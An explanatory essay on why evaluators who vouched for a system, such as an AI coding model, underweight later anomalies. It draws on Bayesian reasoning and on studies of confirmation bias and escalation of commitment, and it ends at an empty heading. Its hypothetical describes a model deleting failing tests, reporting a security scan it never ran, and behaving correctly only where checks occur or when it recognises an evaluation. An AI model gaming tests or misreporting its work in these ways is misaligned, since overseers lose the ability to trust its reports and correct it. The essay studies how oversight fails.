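# How evaluators who have vouched for a system come to discount later anomalies

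## What does it mean to discount anomalies in something one has vouched for?

People vouch for things as part of their work. A manager recommends a candidate, an inspector certifies an aircraft part, an intelligence officer reports that a source is reliable, and a safety team clears an AI model for release. Sometimes evidence later emerges that the judgement was wrong, and the person who made it often has to assess that evidence. Researchers who study performance ratings, espionage, product regulation and AI all ask whether that person gives the evidence due weight, and whether having vouched makes this harder.

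A hypothetical reviewer at a software firm spends two weeks testing a coding model, an AI system that writes and edits programs, and signs a memo saying that the firm's engineers can rely on it. Over the next month she learns of three anomalies. The model deleted a failing test while fixing a bug. Its summary of another job lists a security scan that doesn't appear in the server log. A pricing function it wrote is right for every value in the test suite but wrong for most others. She has an explanation for each: the test was out of date anyway, the logging service had been dropping entries that week, and the specification never mentioned the other values. Because each explanation is plausible, she leaves the memo as it is.

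The memo is an endorsement, a recorded judgement that a source or system is sound enough to rely on. Each odd result is an anomaly, an observation that is more likely if the endorsed source or system is unsound than if it is sound. For example, a sound model occasionally deletes a test, but a model that cheats on its tests does so more often. The dropped log entries are a benign explanation, an account of the anomaly in which the model is still sound.

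The reviewer could have checked that explanation. An hour with the logging team would probably tell her whether entries went missing on that server on that day. Most of the code the model writes is harder to check. Properly checking a four-thousand-line program that depends on the tax rules of thirty countries might take as long as writing it from scratch. Such a program is a hard-to-audit output, meaning that the evaluator cannot check its correctness with an acceptable amount of time and effort. A benign explanation for something odd in the program can last a long time because nobody runs the check that would disprove it.

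How much an anomaly should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If a scan goes missing in 1 job in 100 with sound models and in 1 job in 20 with unsound ones, the ratio is five in favour of "unsound". Discounting means giving the anomaly less weight than that ratio warrants. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological literature, describes evidence that people often consider how probable an observation is if their favoured hypothesis is true, but not how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A benign explanation makes this omission easy because it shows only that a sound model could have produced the anomaly, which is nearly always true.

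Most discounting looks like reasoning to the person doing it. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) uses examples from the history of science and from classrooms to sort people's responses to data that contradict their theory into seven kinds. A person can ignore the data, reject them as faulty, declare them outside the theory's scope, set them aside for later, reinterpret them, make peripheral changes to the theory, or change its core. Only a change to the core gives up what the person believed. *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) tested the list on new evidence. The list largely held up, and the paper added an eighth response, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid. The reviewer's remark about the logging service is a rejection. Her remark about the specification is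 a reinterpretation, since she accepts that the function fails but denies that the failure reflects on the model.

Any of these responses can be correct, since logging services do drop entries. But people also respond this way when the data are good. Chinn and Brewer recount a 1982 study by Pickering and Monts of chemistry undergraduates whose laboratory results were correct but contradicted what they believed. Of the students, 45% said the data were wrong, and nearly half of those gave only a vague reason or simply asserted it. In a 1986 experiment by Gorman, people trying to discover a rule knew that any result contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often threw out the contradictory results, apparently assuming that these were among the 20%. An evaluator who knows that her tests are a bit unreliable can dismiss anomalies in the same way.

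### Three conditions

A case shows a vouching evaluator discounting an anomaly only if three things are true of it:

1. The evaluator had endorsed the thing beforehand.
2. The anomaly reached that evaluator.
3. The evaluator gave it less weight than a fresh evaluator would have, meaning someone who judges the same evidence without having given the endorsement.

Signed memos and e-mail recipient lists can often establish whether someone endorsed a system and whether the bad news reached them. But documents don't record how much weight the person gave that news, only what they decided, which was usually to carry on. That decision doesn't prove they discounted the anomaly, because a person can weigh an anomaly correctly and still carry on.

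The reviewer has seen two weeks of good test results. A colleague who has seen only the three anomalies will be more alarmed than she is, and he should be, because he hasn't seen those results. For a fair comparison, he would have to read the test results before the anomalies. Any remaining difference in their alarm would be an endorsement effect, the part of discounting that comes from having vouched. If he also dismissed the missing scan, both of them might be discounting it, but her signature on the memo would not be the reason.

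Hindsight makes the comparison even harder. People remember a case because the source was false or the product dangerous, and they reinterpret every earlier reassurance in that light. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who said that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery "will be right 95% of the time". His figure is only a rule of thumb. But if something like it holds for alarms about endorsed products and sources, an evaluator who dismisses false alarms for good reasons and one who is protecting an old judgement will behave identically in about nineteen cases out of twenty. Inquiries examine the twentieth case, and investigators cannot tell from its outcome alone which kind of evaluator they are dealing with.

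Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who makes the original choice and who inherits it. Outside the laboratory, a fresh evaluator with the same file is rarely available. The nearest substitutes are a second agency, a successor in the post or an outside auditor, but they differ from the original evaluator in more than not having vouched for the system. They may have different information or incentives, and a rival agency may want to find fault.

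### Biases that look similar

Confirmation bias is the broadest of the tendencies that can be mistaken for an endorsement effect. Nickerson defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. An engineer who has never approved anything, and has only heard that the coding model is excellent, shows this bias when he assumes that the missing scan is a logging fault.

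People can show this bias even when they have no personal stake and have vouched for nothing. In a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, people learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and try to find the rule by proposing other triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only successive even numbers. If the rule is "numbers increasing in size", every triplet they propose fits, and they never find out that their guess is wrong.

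In one passage, Nickerson writes that once people have taken a position on an issue, their main purpose becomes defending it, and their treatment of evidence can go from even-handed to highly biased. This is close to a description of the endorsement effect. But people can take a position without putting their name to a judgement that others will act on, and they usually believed the position before they took it. To isolate the effect of vouching, one has to compare the evaluator with someone who holds the same favourable belief on the same evidence but never vouched for the system.

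Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe the sunk cost effect as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it. A firm shows this effect if it keeps using the coding model only because it has paid for a three-year licence, even if nobody there ever judged the model sound.

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known questionnaire, students imagined running an airline company and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar after a competitor had brought out a better one. With $10 million already invested and the project 90% complete, 41 of 48 students would spend the remaining research money to finish it. With nothing yet invested, 10 of 60 would spend $1 million to start. When Arkes and Blumer changed the story so that the company belonged to someone else, 37 of 58 would finish the plane and 2 of 37 would start it. Most of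 the sunk-cost effect therefore remains when the person deciding had no part in the original investment, which is good reason to distinguish it from vouching.

The separation is not perfectly clean, though. Students were more willing to finish their own plane (85%) than another company's (64%), which might reflect personal responsibility, but a similar comparison with ski trips found no such difference, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion. They also found that students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those who had not. Money spent can therefore affect how people judge the prospects as well as their willingness to continue. When the same manager has approved a product and paid for it, the influence of the spending will be hard to separate from that of personal responsibility. All of these answers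 came from students on paper, with no money at stake.

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's output, whether or not one has endorsed the machine. Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, 2026). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a software agent links a small change in the user interface to an unrelated bug report, and the programmer approves the link without checking. The programmer can make this mistake without ever having vouched for the agent. But by approving the link he has endorsed it, so if a colleague later points out that it looks wrong, the initial automation bias could lead to an endorsement effect.

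Failing to look at an anomaly is different from discounting it. If the report of the missing scan sits unread in the reviewer's inbox, she has not discounted it, because she never weighed it. Overwork is a common cause. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with automated systems, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An evaluator may also stop looking because she has vouched for the system. That would be a consequence of the endorsement, but it calls for a different remedy than underweighting evidence she has already seen, because she needs to see the report before anyone can help her judge it.

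### Learned systems

An ordinary program does what its code specifies. If a food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a programmer put that feature there. Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, uses this example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* to contrast such programs with AI models, which he describes as "grown more than they are built".

A language model is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training and not from rules that its makers wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. During training the network produces an output, and an algorithm compares it with what the developers wanted and adjusts the weights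 to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The trained network can write working code, although nobody has given it a rule for doing so.

Anyone who has the file can read the weights, but they are of little use one at a time. A weight of 0.8 between two units means that a higher value in the first raises the value in the second. But what the first unit responds to depends on the weights leading into it, the second unit's effect depends on the weights leading out of it, and so on through billions of numbers. If the coding model tends to delete tests that fail, that tendency comes from the joint effect of a great many weights, most of which also affect other behavior. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers examined single units in language models and found that the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

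Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computations a trained network performs, have made some progress. Anthropic's team had by then identified more than 30 million recognisable concepts in a medium-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later review, is more pessimistic. It reports that most methods work only on small models or fragments of large ones, and that researchers have no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful to what the network does. On both accounts, evaluators are still far from being able to tell what a model will do by examining its internals. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's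 Weights* (2026) adds that these methods need activations, the values that pass through a network while it runs, or some other access to its internal states, which makes using them closer to watching the system work than to reading its code.

An evaluator who endorses a learned system is therefore relying mostly on how it behaved in a sample of tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks in testing does not mean they are low, and that models increasingly recognise some tasks as evaluations and behave differently in them. Developers also keep adjusting models after release, so the model the reviewer approved in March may have different weights by June under the same name.

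If an ordinary program deleted a test, an evaluator could trace the deletion to a line of code and check whether her benign explanation was right. With a learned system, she can rerun the job many times and count how often the model deletes the test. Even if it never does so again, she still does not know why it did the first time.

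## When is it reasonable to explain an anomaly away?

The reviewer who vouched for the coding model cannot find out why it deleted the test, but she still has to decide how far the deletion should lower her confidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

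Suppose her two weeks of testing left her with odds of 19 to 1 that the model is sound, a probability of 95%. Suppose also that each of her three anomalies is four times as likely if the model is unsound as if it is sound, so that each one divides her odds by four. If one anomaly doesn't make the others more or less likely, whether the model is sound or unsound, the three together divide the odds by 64. That leaves odds of about 0.3 to 1, or a probability of about 23%. She should now think that the model is probably unsound, but whether she should withdraw the memo depends on how bad it would be to withdraw it if the model is sound or to let it stand if the model is unsound.

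If she instead treats each anomaly as only 1.5 times as likely from an unsound model as from a sound one, she divides the odds by about 3.4 and ends at 85%. Because she has lowered her confidence every time, she may well feel she is responding to the evidence. But she would need eight anomalies to fall below even odds, rather than the three she needs with the correct ratio.

Her signature on the memo may not explain the whole gap, because people with nothing at stake also underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people online a card from one of two decks, which a computer had picked at random. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, and estimated the chance that the card came from each. They underreacted to the card when the likelihood ratio was above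 about 1.8 and overreacted when it was well below that. On the curve the researchers fitted to the answers, people treat a ratio of 4 as if it were about 3.1. A reviewer who read all three anomalies that way would end at 39%.

| How the reviewer reads each anomaly | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, as 4 | 83% | 54% | 23% |
| As the card players would, as 3.1 | 86% | 66% | 39% |
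| As 1.5 | 93% | 89% | 85% |

Nobody in the experiment had vouched for a deck, so a fair test for an endorsement effect would compare a reviewer who had vouched with someone whose estimate is roughly 39%, not with someone who calculates perfectly and whose estimate would be 23%. The 39% is only a rough guide because the card players started from even odds and could work out the exact ratio. They also gave too little weight to several signals taken together, so a fresh evaluator might end up above 39%.

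### When staying confident is correct

If a system's record is strong enough, an evaluator can give every anomaly its full weight and still be confident in the system. Had the reviewer started with odds of 999 to 1 that the model was sound, the same three anomalies would have left her at about 16 to 1, or 94%. Whether that confidence is reasonable depends on whether her starting odds were justified. If a sound model passes every test and an unsound one fails one in ten, she would need 66 clean, independent tests to move from even odds to 999 to 1.

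*Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who says that a coyote walked past her house. You believe her, because there are coyotes in the hills nearby. If she says it was a polar bear, you assume that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. The essay uses this to question whether confirmation bias can be separated from normal reasoning. In principle it can, because a reasonable listener who doubts the polar bear still becomes slightly more inclined to believe in it, and enough independent witnesses would convince him, whereas a biased listener would find something wrong with each new witness.

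A doubtful instrument is another good reason to stay calm. The missing scan counts against the model only if the server log is working, and Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that people who blame such a background assumption are often reasoning correctly. He uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to divide the blame. If L is the probability that the log works, given that the model is sound, then

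P(sound, after the missing scan) = P(sound) × (1 − L) / (1 − L × P(sound))

If the reviewer starts out 95% confident that the model is sound, her confidence falls only to 90% if the log works half the time, but to 66% if it works nine times in ten and to 16% if it works 99 times in 100. The formula assumes that an unsound model would certainly have left a scan missing, which makes these falls steeper than they would be in practice. Still, the strength of her excuse depends on how unreliable she had reason to think the log was before it showed a missing scan. If she blames the log, she should also put less trust in the entries showing that the model did run its scans.

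The rarity of the anomaly also matters. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe someone who reasons correctly but isn't sure that her information comes from the process she has been told about. She averages the likelihoods for a source that works as described and one that doesn't, weighted by how far she trusts the source. This usually pulls the likelihood ratio towards one. Suppose an alarm goes off for 80% of unsound models and 20% of sound ones. If the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the alarm is broken and goes off half the time regardless, the ratio falls from 4 to about 3.3. For an alarm that detects a much rarer fault, with rates of 0.8% and 0.2%, the ratio is also 4 if the alarm works. But the same 10% doubt cuts it to 1.1, because a broken alarm is now by far the most likely reason for it to go off.

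Noor and Yang give the example of an e-mail in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam. They also show that such doubts lead to a form of confirmation bias without any mistake in the reasoning. This is a problem for an evaluator because the most serious faults may also be the rarest, which gives her a good reason to disbelieve the first report of one. But her doubt is about the report, and she can often check that with far less effort than it takes to test the model.

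Finally, several anomalies may have one cause. If a misconfigured server produced all three of the reviewer's anomalies, she should divide her odds by four only once, which leaves her at 83%. She can check this explanation by finding out whether other programs on that server also had trouble.

### When the explanations pile up

The reviewer's own explanations were unrelated, as she blamed an old test, then the logging service, then the specification. After the first anomaly, there is an 83% probability that the model is sound, and so that some benign explanation is right, which is a good reason to lean towards one. But suppose she then treats the matter as settled and returns to being 95% confident that the model is sound. A benign explanation will again look 83% likely at each of the next two anomalies. She will accept three explanations, each probably right when taken alone. But all three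 anomalies can have benign explanations only if the model is sound, and the probability of that after three anomalies is 23%.

She has also counted the explanations twice. Suppose an anomaly has a ratio of 4 because it turns up in 20% of jobs with unsound models and 5% of jobs with sound ones. Old tests and dropped log entries already account for that 5%, so thinking of one of them afterwards gives her no new reason to lower the ratio. She would have a new reason if the logging team confirmed that the service failed that afternoon.

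Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, model a closely related habit, which they call "double updating". People first interpret an unclear signal in light of what they already believe, then revise their beliefs as if the interpretation were the signal. An earlier version of the paper, *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that this saves effort but loses information, because people keep the interpretation and discard the signal. If the reviewer remembers the missing scan only as a "logging fault", she won't be able to weigh it together with the next anomaly.

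A minimum standard for evidence can have the same effect. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) models people who ignore any signal whose likelihood ratio is too small. With a cut-off of five, the reviewer would ignore all three anomalies, and would also ignore thirty more of the same strength.

An explanation invented to save a theory can still be right. Gershman gives the example of Uranus, which did not move as Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams worked out that an unseen planet would account for the discrepancy, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the orbit without it. Le Verrier could not have known from the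 form of the two explanations which was right, but both predicted a planet that astronomers could look for.

Many benign explanations would fit almost any anomaly, which weakens them. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* shows why with two cave-dwellers who predict what a rock will do when it is dropped. Grek gives a 95% chance that it will fall. Thag divides his bets equally between falling, rising and doing something else, which gives each about 33%. When the rock falls, the evidence favours Grek by about three to one, because she risked more on that outcome. The explanation that a logging fault lost some entries takes a similar risk, since it implies that other jobs lost entries on the same day. "The specification never mentioned it" would excuse almost any wrong answer outside the test suite, so the particular wrong answer the reviewer found gives it very little support.

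People come up with such explanations easily, even for claims they have never endorsed. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, gave 119 people short reports followed by a fact that did not fit. One report, which a psychologist had based on tests "of uncertain validity", described a student called Tom W. as orderly, self-centred and unsympathetic. Participants then learned that Tom was training to teach disabled children. Asked to explain this, 8% questioned the report and 75% added an extra hypothesis, such as that Tom had had a hard time growing up and wanted to help others. In a scenario about the physical world, 60% questioned the report. Across all three scenarios, 37% of answers questioned the report and 52% added an extra hypothesis.

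These answers may not be errors, since self-centred people sometimes become teachers. But the participants had read a warning about the tests, and hardly anyone used it in Tom's case. A manager who tells a similar story to defend a colleague she recommended may only be doing what most people do for a stranger.

### Misreading the evidence

So far the reviewer has recognized each anomaly as bad news and then explained it away. She might instead mistake it for good news. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) model someone who sometimes does this. The evaluator considers two hypotheses, here that the system is sound and that it is unsound. She receives a series of independent signals, each pointing to the truth with probability θ, which is between one half and one. She always reads a signal correctly if it supports the hypothesis she currently thinks more likely. If it contradicts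 that hypothesis, she misreads it as support with probability q. She doesn't know that she misreads signals, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as she perceives them.

Suppose the system is unsound, the evaluator believes it is sound, and the signals are 70% accurate. Then 30% of the signals wrongly favour the system, and she reads all of those as good. The other 70% are bad, but she misreads three in ten of them as good (q = 0.3), which is another 21% of the total. She perceives 51% of the signals as good and 49% as bad. On average, further testing makes her slightly more confident in the system, even though it is failing 70% of her tests.

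The threshold is q = 1 − 1/(2θ), which is about 0.286 for these signals. Below it, the evaluator always finds out eventually that the system is unsound, though it can take a long time. If she starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the system is sound, she needs four more bad signals than good ones before she thinks it more likely unsound. She reaches that point after ten signals on average if she misreads none, and after 80 on average at q = 0.25. At q = 0.3 she has about a 15% chance of never reaching it, and if she does, it takes 200 signals on average. At q = 0.5 the chance of never reaching it is 92%.

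Rabin and Schrag also prove that an evaluator who misreads contrary evidence, however rarely, will almost certainly keep a wrong initial belief forever if the signals are close enough to uninformative. With signals that are 55% accurate, for example, the tipping point is a misreading rate of only one in eleven. In one of their examples, with signals of about that accuracy, a person who starts out only 60% sure of the wrong hypothesis and misreads a third of the contrary evidence has nearly an 80% chance of never giving it up.

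An outsider who knows about the bias can partly correct for it. If an evaluator has believed in a system throughout, the outsider should assume that she has misread some of the bad signals and is too confident. If she believed in it for a long time and has only just turned against it, she is probably not confident enough in her new view, because for most of that time she was misreading the evidence against the system. Her late, hesitant doubt may therefore deserve more attention than she gives it.

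The best evidence that people misread signals like this comes from experiments in which the researchers supply the initial belief. Rabin and Schrag describe one from 1983, in which Darley and Gross asked 70 undergraduates to judge the abilities of a nine-year-old girl. Some saw her in a well-off neighbourhood and others saw her in a poor one. Students who saw only this put her reading at an average grade level of 4.29 if the neighbourhood was well-off and 3.90 if it was poor. Other students from each group also watched the same video of her answering some questions well and others badly, and their ratings were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71.

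Evidence is easier to misread when it needs more interpretation. A teacher can read an odd essay answer as creative or stupid, but has less freedom in judging a multiple-choice test. Similarly, an evaluator is probably unlikely to misread a program's crash, but more likely to misread output that needs interpretation.

A colleague who shares the reviewer's confidence but hasn't endorsed the system would also have a q above zero, so an endorsement effect would appear as a higher q in the reviewer. Rabin and Schrag keep q fixed, so their model can be used to calculate the effect of such a difference over a long run of evidence, but it gives no reason to expect one.

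### Outputs that nobody checks

The four-thousand-line tax program is an extreme case of a weak signal. If the reviewer cannot practically tell whether it is right, a sound model and an unsound one will both give her a program that looks fine. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, and receiving the program should leave her confidence where it was. *Update Yourself Incrementally* states the general principle that before making any observation, you should expect your confidence to move down as much as up, on average. If nothing the reviewer might see in the program could lower her trust, seeing it should not raise her trust either.

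It is easy to give such outputs a little credit anyway. Suppose she counts each unchecked program as very mild support, with a ratio of 1.05 in the model's favour. After 100 programs, her odds have grown by a factor of about 130, from 19 to 1 to roughly 2,500 to 1. If she then counts the three anomalies at their full weight of four each, her odds fall to 39 to 1, or about 97.5%. She is still more confident than when she signed the memo, although the only real evidence she has gained since then counts against the model.

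The experiment with the decks of cards suggests that this mistake comes naturally. When Augenblick and colleagues showed people a card that was equally likely to come from either deck, 96% of the answers correctly stayed at 50%. When the card was very slightly informative, people treated it as about twice as strong as it was, and on the fitted curve they would read a ratio of 1.05 as about 1.09. People can ignore evidence they know is worthless, but they may not ignore the fact that an unchecked program compiles and has tidy comments, because that doesn't look worthless.

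Sometimes it is reasonable to count a lack of reported problems in a model's favor. If one in twenty programs from an unsound model would crash in a way that users were bound to report, and a sound model's programs never did, then each program without a reported crash would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 in favor of the model being sound. The reviewer has to be able to say how she would have learned of a failure, because some failures, such as a pricing rule that is slightly wrong for one kind of Portuguese company, might never be noticed.

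More often the credit comes from double updating. A teacher who knows that a student is good may reasonably give her the benefit of the doubt on an unclear exam answer. Rabin and Schrag point out that the mistake is to treat the resulting mark as further evidence that she is good. Similarly, a reviewer who is 95% sure of the model can assume that an unread program is probably right, but she can't then count it among the things the model got right. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) found similar behaviour in an experiment on financial advice, where participants used unclear signals about an adviser to confirm their first impressions. Almost two thirds of them made choices that fitted a model of learning with limited memory.

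A larger sample does not correct the error. *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022) gives a formula for where a person's beliefs will settle if they read ambiguous signals this way.

If 60% of a model's outputs are right, but half of all its outputs are too hard to check and the evaluator assumes those are all right, the formula in *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* implies that she will end up believing 80% are right. Seeing a thousand more outputs would only make her more confident in that figure.

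She might fall back on the outputs she can check. If the model has been right every time someone looked, it seems fair to assume that it is right the rest of the time, provided it behaves the same way when nobody can look. Suppose the model is one of 1,000, of which 950 are sound. Another 40 are careless and get one output in ten wrong, whatever the task. The last 10 are selective, always right where someone can check and wrong one time in ten elsewhere. The odds that the model is sound are again 19 to 1.

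After 50 clean checks, the model is very unlikely to be careless, and the odds that it is sound have risen to about 93 to 1. After 500 they are 95 to 1, and further checks won't raise them, because a selective model passes every check that a sound one does. This limit depends entirely on how common selective models were at the start. With 40 selective models and 10 careless ones, it would be about 24 to 1, hardly better than before the checking started.

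A source can be selective only if it can somehow tell which outputs people will check. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them, which is one reason to take the possibility seriously. Human sources can often tell as well. Intelligence services had this problem with false sources such as the Iraqi defector Curveball and the KGB officer GTPROLOGUE, since an informant can mix facts that a service can confirm with claims that it can't. A source that understands its evaluator's habits has a further advantage. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) proves, for a generalised version of Rabin and Schrag's model, that if someone has any chance at all of misreading a signal, another party can leave her worse off on average.

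To learn about the unchecked outputs, the evaluator has to check some of them, and the source must not be able to predict which ones. If she picked 20 of the hard outputs at random and found no errors, her odds would rise from 95 to 1 to about 780 to 1. No number of checks that the source could foresee would have raised them that far. But these programs went unchecked because they took too much work to check.

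## Does vouching for someone change how their later work is judged?

Measuring an endorsement effect requires two groups who see the same bad news, one that made the original choice and one that inherited it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) did this with a role-playing exercise for 240 business students. Each played an executive at a company with falling profits and read ten years of sales and earnings for its consumer and industrial products divisions. About half the students decided which division should get an extra $10 million for research and development. The rest read that someone else had made that decision.

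The story then jumped ahead five years. Some students learned that the favoured division had returned to profit while the other sank further into loss, and some learned the reverse. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions in whatever proportion they chose.

Staw looked for escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a failing choice because one made it. Students who had chosen a division and then saw it fail gave it 64.8% of the new money on average, or about $13 million. Those who saw their chosen division succeed gave it 46%, or about $9 million. Students gave far more to a failing division if they had chosen it than if they had inherited it, but they gave about the same to a successful division either way.

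This looks like discounting, but the students were allocating money, and nobody asked them how good the division was. A student who gives more to a failing division may be dismissing the losses, or may take them seriously and conclude that the division needs help. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) argue in *Escalation Bias* that the case never gave students the return each division would earn on new money, which they needed to make the decision, so a student could sensibly have backed either one.

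### Trying the investment task again

Armstrong and colleagues ran the task with 365 students, using Staw's figures but changing the investment to advertising or product design. All the students made the first decision. Across seven comparisons, students told that their division was failing gave it an average of 54.1% of the new money, compared with 55.2% among students told that it was thriving. The students with bad news gave less in five of the seven comparisons. In one experiment, 78 of 127 students said afterwards that they had wanted more information.

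These results cast doubt on Staw's most striking finding, that people invest more in a choice when it fails than when it succeeds. They are weaker evidence about vouching, because no one in these experiments had inherited the first decision. People who made that decision could invest the same amount after good and bad news and still invest more than people who inherited it.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, did include inheritors. They translated Staw's case into Polish and recruited participants online and by word of mouth. After they removed people who had finished suspiciously fast or slowly, 365 remained. They found no escalation, as participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, whether or not they had chosen it. The sample was about one and a half times the size of Staw's, which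 gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Staw had asked the choosers to write a short justification of their decision. Białek and colleagues left this out, partly because writing reasons down also helps people remember what they read. But endorsements usually come with reasons, like the memo the reviewer at the software firm wrote, and someone who has only ticked a box has vouched for less. The omission is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Armstrong and colleagues did ask their students for reasons and still saw no sign that the students gave more money after failure than after success.

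Researchers still use Staw's task, lately with language models as well as people, and the results remain mixed. Białek and colleagues mention one experiment in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Staw's experiment; the Polish one failed and the other had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports a preregistered attempt, with the plan fixed in advance, that found "partial support" for Staw.

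In a working organisation, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the advice that a firm should not let the person who made the first decision about a project make the later ones. They found conditional support for it. But according to Armstrong and colleagues, the study showed no general tendency to escalate, and Barton and colleagues suspected that this was because their participants were making a familiar kind of decision about selling expenses. If so, the students in the other experiments may have relied on their earlier choice partly because they had little else to base a decision on.

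### Rating a manager one has promoted

An evaluator who has vouched for someone is usually asked for a judgement, so experiments on performance ratings are closer to her situation than experiments on budgets. In *Performance Evaluation in a Dynamic Context*, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) had 298 business students play a vice-president of a retail chain. Some students read about three internal candidates and promoted one to run a store. Others learned that a predecessor had made the promotion. Everyone then saw figures suggesting that the new store manager was doing badly. They recommended a pay rise, judged the manager's potential for further promotion, and forecast the store's sales and profits.

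Students who had promoted the manager themselves judged him more favorably on every measure than those who had inherited him. Their average rating for further promotion was 4.56, compared with 3.87 from the other group, according to the older study's figures as reported in Morrison's master's thesis, *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Managerial Decision Making* (2013). They also recommended more pay and more holiday for him, and were less willing to demote him or lay him off.

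Morrison's test statistics imply gaps of 0.27 to 0.47 standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size. The gap in the promotion ratings is about 0.31. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average promoter rated the manager higher than roughly 62% of the inheritors did, compared with 50% if promoting him had made no difference. So the effect was real but modest, and most of the variation between students was unrelated to who had promoted him.

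Even this gap isn't necessarily discounting. Suppose half of the students who read the three files would promote a candidate called Ann and think she has an 80% chance of being a good manager, while the other half put the chance at 50%. Every student who promotes Ann therefore starts at 80%. But the students who are told that a predecessor promoted her include both kinds, so they start at 65% on average.

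Now everyone sees sales figures that are four times as likely from a bad manager as from a good one. If they all follow Bayes' rule, the 80% falls to 50% and the 50% falls to 20%. The promoters end up at 50%, while the inheritors average 35%. Ann's promoters rate her 15 percentage points higher, even though every student has given the sales figures their full weight.

Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the experimenter can decide who gets to choose but not whom they will like. A better design would have every student name a favourite, then tell a random half that a predecessor had already promoted that person. Both groups would think equally well of their favourite before the bad news, but only one group would have made the promotion.

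### Favouring the chosen or marking down the rejected

A hirer might rate the person she chose at 70 and the person she turned down at 60, even though both did equally good work. She may have been generous to the first, hard on the second, or both. Only the generosity is an endorsement effect. To tell the two apart, researchers need her to rate equally good work by a third person whom she neither chose nor rejected. A rating of 60 would mean she is favouring her choice, and a rating of 70 would mean she is marking down the person she rejected.

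In 1988 Schoorman, who had worked on the experiment with the store manager, looked for both tendencies in a large public-sector organisation. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes his study. Supervisors rated employees they had helped to hire and had wanted above those they had no part in hiring. They rated employees they had helped to hire but hadn't wanted below those they had no part in hiring, though by a smaller margin.

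Of the rating studies, only Schoorman's had people judge employees they actually worked with. Its supervisors are also the most likely to have been right, because supervisors who are good at spotting talent will tend to want the people who go on to do well. Schoorman had no outside measure of the employees' work to check the ratings against.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, Slaughter and Greguras (2008) had 210 participants act as supervisors and choose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a later session, participants rated the performance of the candidate they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or a third salesperson whose application they had never seen. They rated the chosen candidate too highly but did not mark down the rejected one. Slaughter and Greguras concluded that the bias came from favouring the chosen candidate.

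However, participants had read the chosen candidate's file and presumably found something to like in it, but had read nothing about the unseen salesperson. Part of the extra credit could therefore come from the file rather than from having chosen the candidate. This would also affect the result for the rejected candidate, whose file participants had read too. If good things in that file helped the candidate and the rejection hurt, the two effects could have cancelled out and looked like no bias.

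### Paid managers and outside experts

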